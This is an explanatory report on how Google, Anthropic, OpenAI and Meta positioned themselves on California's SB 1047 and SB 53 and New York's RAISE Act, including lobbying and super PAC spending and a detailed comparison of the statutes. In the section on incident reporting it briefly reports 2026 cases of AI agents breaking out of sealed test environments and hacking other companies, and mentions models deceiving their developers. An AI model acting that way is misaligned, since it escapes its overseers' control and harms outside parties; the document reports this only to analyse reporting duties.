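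Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a statement quoted at length by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that Anthropic had turned its policy proposals into legislative language because federal policymakers wanted to see it, and that the draft didn't contain everything the company wanted. He said federal law should override state AI safety laws only narrowly, in exchange for a generally stronger and broader standard. Hashim reported that Cimino called the draft's wording on this "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. The new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

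Cimino said the burden of proof for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that the government could never use the power, but he defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse. He also said the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion came directly from California law. The numbers do come from that law, SB 53, but it uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for and write about. Anthropic's draft would use them to determine when the government could block a model, and would also require the danger to be imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

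The narrow power to block models fits Anthropic's 2024 letters, in which the company accepted state action against imminent catastrophes and worried about the overuse of court orders. The lack of any power to update the rules is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. Amodei had suggested in an August 2024 letter that detailed rules might make sense within two to three years, and the draft appeared 26 months later. Anthropic had also asked for adaptable rules when it endorsed SB 53.

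On 7 December, Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also acknowledged mistakes in the process. This makes the draft weaker evidence of what Amodei himself wanted, but it was what Anthropic's lobbyists were showing to Congress.

### How Anthropic's position differed from Google's

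| Point | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Own safety framework | Since 2023 | Since May 2024 |
| SB 1047 | "Support if amended", then cautiously favourable | Opposed in its own name; reportedly "oppose unless amended" |
| Changes sought to SB 1047 | Public in full | Not public |
| SB 53 | Endorsed before it passed | No known public position |
| RAISE Act | Concerns in June 2025, support after the signing | No known public position |
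| Federal law | Should override state safety laws only if it is strong | Backed a 2025 provision effectively barring state AI regulation; proposed an industry-based regulator in 2026 |

Google and Anthropic had both written safety frameworks before the legislature voted on SB 1047, so having one doesn't explain why they took different sides. Anthropic used its framework to argue for legislation, reasoning that if a careful company could follow such a policy without much trouble, the state could require its competitors to have one too and punish any company that lied about it. Google hasn't said publicly whether state law should make its framework binding.

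Google and Anthropic were closer on federal law, since both wanted national rules to replace at least some state ones. But Anthropic supported SB 53 and the rewritten RAISE Act because Congress hadn't acted, while in 2025 Google lobbied for Congress to stop states from regulating AI at all.

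## OpenAI's and Meta's positions

OpenAI shared Google's preference for federal law, but it gave its reasons in public. On 21 August 2024, the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom, OpenAI sent Wiener a letter headed "oppose" and signed by Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer (OpenAI, 2024). PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* noted that the company also emailed the letter to a news site. Unlike Google's letter, OpenAI's is public in full.

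### OpenAI's case for federal action

Kwon argued that SB 1047 dealt with national security, which is the federal government's job. The bill aimed to prevent harms such as attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Kwon wrote that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the intelligence agencies had the expertise to manage those risks. He said the country would be less well protected if states competed for the same few experts. He also thought that one set of federal rules, rather than a patchwork of state laws, would help the United States compete with China.

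The shortage of experts is a good reason for federal agencies to run the most sensitive tests. It's a weaker objection to SB 1047, because developers would have written the protocols and done most of the testing themselves. California would still have needed some experts to check that work, and Anthropic had also worried that the state lacked experience.

Kwon's argument also depended on Congress, which hadn't acted. He named three federal bills that OpenAI supported, which he described as backing the new US AI Safety Institute, widening access to research resources, and teaching people about AI. None of that would have required a developer to publish or follow a safety framework. The commitments OpenAI and other companies had made to the White House were voluntary.

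Kwon suggested that the states deal with biased hiring software and deepfakes, and help build data centres and power plants. This is close to the trade associations' view that states should regulate particular uses of AI but not the development of large models.

Like Google, OpenAI warned that the bill would damage California. Kwon predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave, and quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Californian member of Congress, who said companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". Wiener called the claim that companies would leave a "tired argument", Fortune (2024) reported, and again pointed out that moving away wouldn't free them from the bill. As in his response to Google, he didn't address the threat to withhold products.

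Wiener also replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was nearly right. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the attorney general's enforcement role and a planned Board of Frontier Models, but only to argue that such work should be left to the federal government. He didn't ask for changes to any of them. Anthropic had given Wiener a list of amendments he could accept or refuse, but no amendment to a state bill could have met OpenAI's demand for federal regulation.

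Wiener also said OpenAI had acknowledged the bill was implementable, which overstates what Kwon wrote. Kwon supported "the intent behind some of its provisions", chiefly the aim of developing frontier models safely. He also thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement, so OpenAI may have raised more specific objections in private.

Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticising the company's approach to safety and its opposition to the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

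### OpenAI's 2025 letter to Newsom

A year later OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with other governments' rules in place of the state's own. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Under his proposal, a developer could satisfy the state's requirements either by signing a parallel framework, such as the European Union's code of practice, or by making a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have qualified by both routes. Lehane noted that it had just announced its intention to sign the European code, and it had also agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate its models for capabilities that matter to national security.

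Lehane didn't name SB 53, but it was the main frontier AI bill before the legislature, and the Assembly passed it a month later. In *The Safe Harbor Trap*, the pseudonymous critic nomadsvagabonds called the proposal an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage" directed at SB 53, meaning that developers would choose whichever rules suited them best.

The European option had some merit. If the code already required much the same as California's bill, as Lehane said, a company could reasonably ask not to do the paperwork twice. But the similarity also meant that a signatory would have little extra to do to comply with SB 53. The federal option was much weaker, because a developer could agree to let an agency test a model for dangerous capabilities without agreeing to publish a framework, report incidents to California or protect whistleblowers. And since Lehane wanted the state to treat developers as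 compliant once they signed, California might have had no power to fine a developer that later broke its promises.

He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers, which SB 53 already largely did. OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day and warned that state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer.

### OpenAI's later support for state laws

OpenAI did not endorse SB 53 before Newsom signed it, according to Fortune (2025). Afterwards, the company said it was "pleased to see" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI had used the word "harmonization" in its August campaign. However, California had not adopted the general exemption that Lehane wanted.

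No OpenAI statement on the RAISE Act has surfaced from before Hochul signed it, but by July 2026 the company was praising both the RAISE Act and California's SB 53. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that New York had shown that other states could adopt California's approach. He called OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that together serve as a national standard while Congress prepares a federal one. He wanted the states to agree on published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits. The audit requirement came from Illinois, because legislators had removed the audit clause from SB 53.

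Like Kwon in 2024, Lehane wanted federal experts to do the highly technical reviews and handle the main national security risks. But OpenAI now accepted state laws on frontier models, provided that they closely resembled one another. Lehane warned that extra provisions could bring back the patchwork.

OpenAI went further in September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company "has supported" SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Any support it gave either bill before the governor signed it was private. Lehane also endorsed four more California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that could assess AI risks. He said OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the four but had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

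The support may well be sincere, but OpenAI risked little by offering it when it did. The legislature had already passed the four bills, so the endorsement could influence only Newsom's decision. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were already law and required much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was also a major donor to Leading the Future, which campaigned against Bores.

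### Meta's letter on SB 1047

Meta objected to SB 1047 two months before OpenAI did, and its objections were more specific. In June 2024 Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, sent Wiener a five-page letter expressing "significant concerns", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The newspaper said this was the first time Meta had publicly opposed state AI regulation.

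Meta's argument began with liability. According to Government Technology, Sherman wrote that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers" because they might be held liable for what other people did with their models.

This risk was greatest for published models such as Meta's Llama. Meta could have been liable for versions of its models that it had never seen, because the June text set a high threshold for fine-tuning. Sherman called the bill's obligations on open-source providers "unrealistic".

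The last step in the argument concerned start-ups, many of which build on published models because they can't afford to train their own. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained the critics' fear that the added liability would discourage companies like Meta from publishing future models, which would hurt those start-ups most. Sherman said the bill would close off "a key avenue" for small businesses to compete.

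Wiener replied, "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both statements were true, but neither addressed Meta's objection. Sherman had argued that start-ups would suffer indirectly, by losing access to free models, and that a company might stop publishing models even if the law allowed it. A better reply would have been that no existing model reached the bill's computing threshold. Start-ups could have kept using the Llama models they already had, and the bill would have affected only later, much larger models.

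Nathan Calvin, speaking for one of the bill's sponsors, answered the point about liability by telling Government Technology that a company imposing a severe risk on the public "without good justification" should be ready to take responsibility for the consequences.

Meta and the sponsors agreed that a developer loses control of a model by publishing it. Meta saw this as a reason to limit the developer's liability, while the sponsors saw it as a reason to make the developer consider the danger before an irreversible release. The sponsors' view is more convincing for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because the bill was meant to discourage such releases. But if nobody can tell which models are that dangerous, Meta's view is more convincing, because a cautious company might also withhold harmless ones.

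Sherman made that complaint about testing, saying the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" because industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use. Stoica told legislators much the same about a week later. But if Kagan's testimony was right, Meta had promised similar safety measures at the Seoul summit a month before. Meta evidently thought it could do some useful testing, even if it didn't want a court to judge the results.

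### Meta on SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Meta was much friendlier towards SB 53. TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* quotes Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan, who said while the bill awaited Newsom's decision that the company supported regulation that balanced guardrails with innovation and that "SB 53 is a step in that direction". He added that parts of the bill could be better. This was not an endorsement, but Google said nothing comparable. Another Meta spokesman, Christopher Sgro, gave reporters almost the same message after the signing.

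Press accounts conflict on what Meta and OpenAI did before then. *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures* (Becker's Hospital Review), citing Politico, reported that neither company publicly opposed SB 53, but Government Technology called them "among the largest and most vocal opponents of the bill". The public statements fit the first account better. Cullinan's was mildly favourable, and Lehane's August letter proposed a way around state rules without attacking the bill by name. Both companies could still have lobbied hard against it in private.

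A company's absence from the California Senate Rules Committee's (2025) list of registered positions is poor evidence that it had no position on the bill. The list, which staff checked on 9 September, includes none of the four companies. It omits Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill the day before, and the Chamber of Progress, which had opposed it in July.

Meta doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the RAISE Act. Like Alphabet, it reportedly spent money lobbying on such bills, and it belongs to Tech:NYC.

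### Meta's super PACs

Meta put $65 million into two super PACs, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026), which summarised a Politico story. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. The two Meta funded, the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, were meant to elect state candidates friendly to AI and to counter what Meta regarded as a flood of burdensome state AI bills.

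Meta described this aim more gently in public. Brian Rice, its vice president of public policy, said the California committee would back candidates of either party who recognised the state's "vital role in AI development", according to The Verge's *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*. Meta now names four such organisations on its website and says they support candidates aligned with its policy priorities.

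The $65 million is about fourteen times what Meta spent on lobbying California officials in 2025. It came too late to elect anyone who voted on SB 53, but a large fund may influence legislators before any of it is spent. In CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which favours AI regulation, argued that legislators who see a company's "war chest" worry that it will one day pay for a campaign against them. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure.

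Wolffe (2026) reported in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the state's 2026 legislative races and helped elect nine business-backed Democrats. A Meta-funded committee supported one winning candidate, Annalisa Perea of Fresno. The new legislature will decide whether to tighten or loosen SB 53.

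### Did Alphabet fund an AI super PAC?

Google and Meta each gave $5 million to a super PAC called California Leads. CalMatters found that the committee's only other funder was SV Angel, Ron Conway's venture capital firm. Conway had opposed the RAISE Act. The committee's operatives included Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Newsom. The committee said that the companies wouldn't pick candidates or shape its strategy, according to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026), a Politico article reposted by Simple News Channel.

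Whether this counts as an AI super PAC is debatable. AI companies paid for it, and it planned to spend on races for the legislature that writes California's AI laws. But none of these accounts describes AI policy as its sole purpose, and Google had other policy interests in Sacramento, including data centres, privacy and payments for news.

There's no sign that Alphabet gave to Leading the Future, the largest of the national AI super PACs. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) lists donors including Brockman, Conway's firm, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI company Perplexity, but not Alphabet. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) doesn't name Google among its main examples of AI donors either. However, Leading the Future is linked to a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors, so Alphabet could have given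 to that group without the gift appearing in the public record.

Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million to a super PAC on the pro-safety side, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Johnson and Kimelman (2026) found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was among the big donors to outside groups in California's legislative races. These were personal donations, so they don't show what Google wanted.

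Google also has less freedom than Meta to run this kind of campaign. Rick Hasen, an election law professor at UCLA, told The Verge that Mark Zuckerberg can in effect spend Meta's money on his own political choices, while no single shareholder can dictate what Google does.

### The four companies compared

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Opposed (own letter, quoted in the press, August 2024); "oppose unless amended" (unconfirmed report of a registered position, July 2024) | No public position found | No public position found |
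| Anthropic | "Support if amended" (own letter, 23 July 2024); benefits "likely outweigh" costs (own letter, 21 August 2024) | Endorsed (own announcement, 8 September 2025) | Concerns (co-founder's posts, June 2025); support after signing (press report, December 2025) |
| OpenAI | Opposed (own letter, 21 August 2024) | No public position found before signing; welcomed the law (press report, September 2025) | No public position found before signing; praised the law (own post, July 2026) |
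| Meta | "Significant concerns" (own letter, quoted in the press, June 2024) | "A step in that direction", with reservations (press report, September 2025) | No public position found |

Google's position on SB 1047 was closest to OpenAI's. Both companies opposed the bill outright in August 2024, after Wiener's main amendments, and warned that it would make California a worse place for AI companies. Google had less reason to share Meta's main worry because it kept control of its most capable models.

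Google's approach to the RAISE Act was closest to Meta's. Neither company took a public position, and both could rely on Tech:NYC to speak for the industry. Google's response to SB 53 differed from those of the other three companies. Anthropic endorsed the bill, Meta praised it mildly, and OpenAI welcomed it after it became law. On all three bills, Google's approach was furthest from Anthropic's.

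Google and Meta also had much larger lobbying operations in Sacramento than the other two. CalMatters counted these sums for lobbying California officials:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | $10 million | Over $3.5 million |
| Meta | Not given | At least $4.6 million |
| Anthropic | None reported | Over $200,000 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $140,000 | Over $155,000 |

Anthropic's $200,000 is its total for the year, so the similar figure San Francisco Public Press gave for SB 53 probably includes spending on other bills. Google's 2024 total also covers its lobbying against a bill to fund journalism. Even so, Google spent over twenty times as much as OpenAI in 2025 while saying far less in public.

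By mid-September 2025, Google had disclosed nearly $700,000 in spending for that year, in quarterly reports that would have run to the end of June. If CalMatters counted the same kinds of spending, about four-fifths of the year's total came in the second half, when Wiener made his last changes to SB 53 and Newsom signed it. CalMatters described Google's lobbying that year as concerning "technology budget funding and generative artificial intelligence". The timing and subject make it more likely that Google lobbied on SB 53, but the browser bill was also moving through the legislature in those months, and the totals don't show what Google asked for.

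Neither Google nor Meta publicly opposed SB 53, but both supported associations that did. Six of the eight opponents on the Senate's September list are groups that Meta says it worked with in 2025. They include TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, which Google was also paying. Meta says that working with a group doesn't mean endorsing its positions.

Meta and Google both made what California calls behested payments, which are donations to charities or other causes at an official's request. Meta made 34 in 2025, totaling $1,245,000. Google made one, for $10,000, in June 2025 at the request of Wiener, who was then steering his bill SB 53 through the Assembly. His office didn't respond to CalMatters' questions. The sum is trivial for Google and doesn't show that it got anything in return, but it shows that Wiener and the company were on good enough terms for him to ask.

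## How the chapter amendments brought New York's law close to California's

When Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she and legislative leaders had already agreed to replace it. The replacement copies most of SB 53, so from 1 January 2027 Google will have much the same duties in New York as it already has in California. The rewrite cut New York's bill down to California's level, but it also created a registration requirement and gave a state office the power to write new rules. Neither SB 53 nor the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 had anything similar.

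### From the June vote to the March signature

Gounardes amended his bill twice shortly before the vote, on 3 and 9 June 2025, according to the bill history on Open States. Both houses passed the second version on 12 June. The late changes may explain some confusion about what the sponsors later gave up. Cooley lists a yearly third-party audit and whistleblower protections among the parts of the original act that the rewrite removed. But the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* that the legislature sent to Hochul contained neither, so Cooley was probably describing an earlier draft.

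The bill reached Hochul on 9 December. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto it unless lawmakers replaced its text with SB 53's, before she and Bores settled on a compromise. She signed it on 19 December with a memo on the deal, which BillTrack50 lists as Approval Memo 76.

Bores's amendment bill, A. 9449, is dated 6 January, the day before the new session opened (New York State Assembly, 2026). Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. The bill repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, rather than editing the June text line by line.

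The June text was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Counting from 19 December, that was 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the replacement. So New York apparently had the stricter law in force for about a week, though there's no sign that the state tried to enforce it. The replacement moved the start date to January 2027.

### The three texts compared

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 |
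| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Trained with over 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Trained with over 10^26 operations | As in SB 53 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates | As in SB 53 |
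| Smaller frontier developers | No duties | Short report on each new model, incident reports, no false statements about risk | As in SB 53 |
| Scale of harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As in SB 53 |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Models trained on another model's outputs | Covered if the original is a frontier model and the copy cost over $5 million in computing power | No special rule | No special rule |
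| Incidents to report | Critical harm, plus thefts of weights, failed controls and other events that show a higher risk of it | Four kinds, most of which require death, injury or catastrophic harm | As in SB 53 |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
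| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Whistleblower protection | None | For some employees | None |
| Registration and fees | None | None | For large frontier developers |
| General power to make rules | None | None | Held by a state office |
| Start date | Ninetieth day after becoming law | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

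### A start-up under each text

The change from a spending test to a revenue test matters most for a company that has raised a lot of money but earned little so far. An example would be a start-up that has spent $150 million on computing power to train one model and has annual revenue of $50 million.

Under the June text, whether the start-up was a "large developer" depended on how it spent the $150 million. The law counted only the cost of a model's final training run, at average published prices for cloud computing. If the start-up spent the whole sum on one final run that used more than 10^26 operations, it qualified and had every duty in the act. A first violation could have cost it $10 million, a fifth of its revenue, and a later one $30 million.

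If $60 million of the $150 million had gone to experiments and abandoned runs, the final run would have cost $90 million and the start-up would have had no duties. It would also have had none if it had trained two models at $75 million each, because neither would have been a frontier model and so neither would have counted towards the $100 million total. Nor would it have had any if it had paid more than $1.50 for every 10^18 operations, because $150 million would then have bought fewer than 10^26 operations.

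The cost of training doesn't matter under SB 53. If the start-up used more than 10^26 operations to train its model, it is a frontier developer, but not a large one, because its revenue is far below $500 million. It doesn't have to write a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. It must still publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It also can't retaliate against the employees SB 53 protects.

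The amended RAISE Act treats the start-up almost the same way SB 53 does. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) lists what the start-up's report on a new model must contain, including the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The start-up would have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of SB 53's 15 days, and wouldn't have to register or pay fees. It wouldn't be fined under the act for ignoring these duties, because the attorney general's penalties, like SB 53's fines, apply only to large frontier developers. New York could still use its other laws, which the act leaves intact.

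Tech:NYC's warning about start-ups was a weak argument for most of them, but it did fit a developer with a $150 million model and few customers. The chapter amendments exempted such developers from nearly all of the law's requirements. This makes sense if the aim is to spare companies that can't afford a compliance department, but less sense as a way to manage risk, because having few customers doesn't make a developer's model any safer.

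The start-up would join the upper category the year after its revenue passed $500 million. It would join sooner if a company with enough revenue took control of it, since affiliates' revenue counts. The revenue of an investor with a minority stake and no control wouldn't count.

The amendments also brought in some companies that the June text had left out. For example, the June text would not have covered a firm with $600 million in revenue that spent $60 million training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but both current laws do. As computing power gets cheaper, more companies will fit that description. Google is large by either measure, so the new test changed its competitors' duties more than its own.

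### Copies and modified models

The June text also covered distillation, which means training a smaller model using a larger one or its outputs. Developers use it to get much of a large model's ability at a lower cost. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computing power for it cost more than $5 million.

In the text that passed, the $5 million threshold applied only to distilled models, though Cooley describes it as part of the test for a large developer. To count as a large developer, a company still had to have spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. A small company that distilled one of Google's models for $6 million would therefore have had a frontier model but no duties. The clause mainly affected the cheaper models that large developers distil from their own best ones.

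The amended act has no separate clause for distilled models. A distilled model is outside the law unless its own training uses more than 10^26 operations, even if it can do almost everything the model it was distilled from can.

The amended act adds the computing power used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. Cooley therefore advised companies that modify frontier models to check whether the law covers them. It probably doesn't cover most of them, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A small firm that adapts someone else's model shouldn't meet that definition. The original developer doesn't take on new duties when others modify its model. The long argument over who was responsible for a fine-tuned model under SB 1047 has no real equivalent in New York's law.

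### What New York gave up

The amendments' largest cut was the June text's ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill's definition of "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing or evaluating it, so the ban might have stopped a developer from using a dangerous model internally before any customer had access. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to stop the violation.

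The amended act has no ban and doesn't mention injunctions. Instead, a large developer must describe how it reviews risks and precautions when deciding whether to deploy a model, and then comply with its own framework. If Google promised in its framework not to release a model with certain capabilities unless specific protections were in place, breaking that promise would violate the act. Without such a promise, the act wouldn't stop the release. New York fully adopted California's position on this point.

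The state also lost access to information. Under the June text, the attorney general and the state's homeland security division could ask to see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended act requires large developers to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. They must keep the redacted material for five years, but the act doesn't give the state an express right to see it.

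The amendments also removed a protection for developers. Under the June text, harm caused by another person counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Those conditions weaken CCIA's complaint that the bill would punish developers for uses they couldn't predict or control. The test in the amended act is whether the model would "materially contribute" to the harm. The difference matters less now, because the act punishes failures to publish, report or keep promises, and doesn't make a developer pay for the harm itself.

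The amendments made the act stricter than the June text in a few places. The June text banned false statements only if the developer made them knowingly, while the amended act bans materially false or misleading statements unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a careless statement can now be a violation. The amended act also adds requirements that large developers publish their reasons within 30 days of materially changing their frameworks and regularly tell the state about risks from using their models internally.

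### The same deadline for fewer incidents

New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but it now applies to a much shorter list of events. Under the June text, a developer had to report the theft or escape of a model's weights, a critical failure of its controls, unauthorised use of a model, or autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. These events counted only if they provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but they did not have to hurt anyone. Under the amended act, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, as in California.

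Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, mentions several cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Under the June text, a developer would probably have had to report such a case within three days if it showed a higher risk of critical harm.

It's much less clear that the amended act would require a report. An incident that causes no injury or catastrophic harm meets the act's definition only if the model deceived its own developer. An agent that broke out of its test environment without deceiving its developer wouldn't qualify.

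Developers will have to report qualifying incidents sooner in New York than in California. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, as JD Supra notes, and have 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, that 24-hour report goes to a suitable authority, such as the police.

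The amended act, like SB 53, lets the state accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so developers may eventually be able to satisfy both states with one federal report. They would still have to send New York a copy.

### The reasons Hochul and the sponsors gave

In her signing memo, Hochul objected that the June bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had some grounds, since the bill required "appropriate" safeguards and banned "unreasonable" risks without saying how to measure either. Its definition of critical harm covered almost any serious crime that a model might commit without human involvement. The amended act limits these crimes to murder, assault, extortion and theft, along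 with cyberattacks.

Vagueness can't explain the whole rewrite, because the agreement removed the release ban when Hochul could have asked for a clearer one. The amended act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the developer decide what to promise on each, so it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

Hochul's public explanation fits the result better. In a statement quoted by GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI*, she said the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind. A shared benchmark is a good reason to use the same definitions and the same $500 million threshold. Differences between states were also a political weakness at the time. Hochul signed the act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according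 to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The White House was still complaining about a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" when Spangler asked it about the RAISE Act the following September.

The sponsors' announcement, published by the New York State Senate, called the act "a new floor for AI safety". Gounardes said the law made clear that innovation and safety "don't have to be at odds", and Bores called the signing "a major victory in what will soon be a national fight", according to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*.

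The texts show more clearly than these statements what the sponsors gave up: the release ban, the state's access to full protocols, most of the reportable incidents and 90% of the maximum fines. Andrews wrote in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the agreed version weakened what the legislature had passed, after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

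The sponsors most clearly kept the 72-hour deadline. They also kept the principle that the fine for a repeat violation can be three times that for a first one, although a $3 million fine is at most 0.6% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. The June bill didn't include the new state office, the registration requirement or the rule-making power. The sponsors may have won these in exchange for their concessions, or Hochul may have wanted them herself.

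### What still differs from California

Some of the remaining differences are small. Unlike California, New York exempts academic research at its accredited colleges and universities. New York's office must also agree to any change in the three-month schedule for summaries of internal risks, while SB 53 lets the developer decide.

Whistleblower protection is the one important area where California's law is stronger. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for them. The amended RAISE Act does neither. Spangler reported that in September 2026 the office of New York's attorney general, Letitia James, publicised its portal for tech workers with information about dangerous AI development. Employees can report concerns there, but any protection from retaliation has to come from other laws.

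New York's registration requirement has no counterpart in California. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if its details change or it transfers ownership of the model.

The act lists no grounds on which the state could reject a developer that files the right information and pays, so this requirement isn't really a licence, though it sounds like one. Most of the required information is fairly basic, such as the developer's names, addresses and contacts.

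The main exception is ownership disclosure. A privately held developer has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company, or one with a publicly traded parent, has to name only owners of 50% or more. Google's parent, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so Google will probably disclose nothing about its ownership that isn't already public.

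The act requires developers to fund the regulator in "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify whether those shares are equal or based on size. Only a handful of companies are likely to register, so the choice could noticeably change how much each one pays. Even so, the cost is very unlikely to matter to Google.

### The new regulator's power to add rules

The June bill sent incident reports to the attorney general and the homeland security division. The amended act sends them to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. Hochul named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. Starting in 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that gives anonymised information about incidents and lists any changes it recommends to the law.

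DIGIT may also adopt regulations to carry out the act, and this power could become the biggest difference from California's law. The act lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requirements to provide information about what happened after an incident or copies of developers' frameworks. Cooley noted that California's agency has no similar power and warned that New York's rules could make the two laws differ more.

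DIGIT might use this power to recover some of what the sponsors lost. It couldn't easily change the definition of a critical safety incident, because the act sets it, but it might require a separate report when someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt. A developer could argue in court that such a rule contradicted the legislature's narrower definition. The office would have much more trouble restoring the release ban, because the additional requirements the act describes all concern sharing information.

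On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. As deputy director, he took charge of implementing the RAISE Act a little over three months before it was due to take effect. Staff from the Department of Financial Services were already working on it, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026).

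WRFA listed the requirements that Hochul announced that day. All of them were already in the act, including a provision that lets members of the public report suspected incidents.

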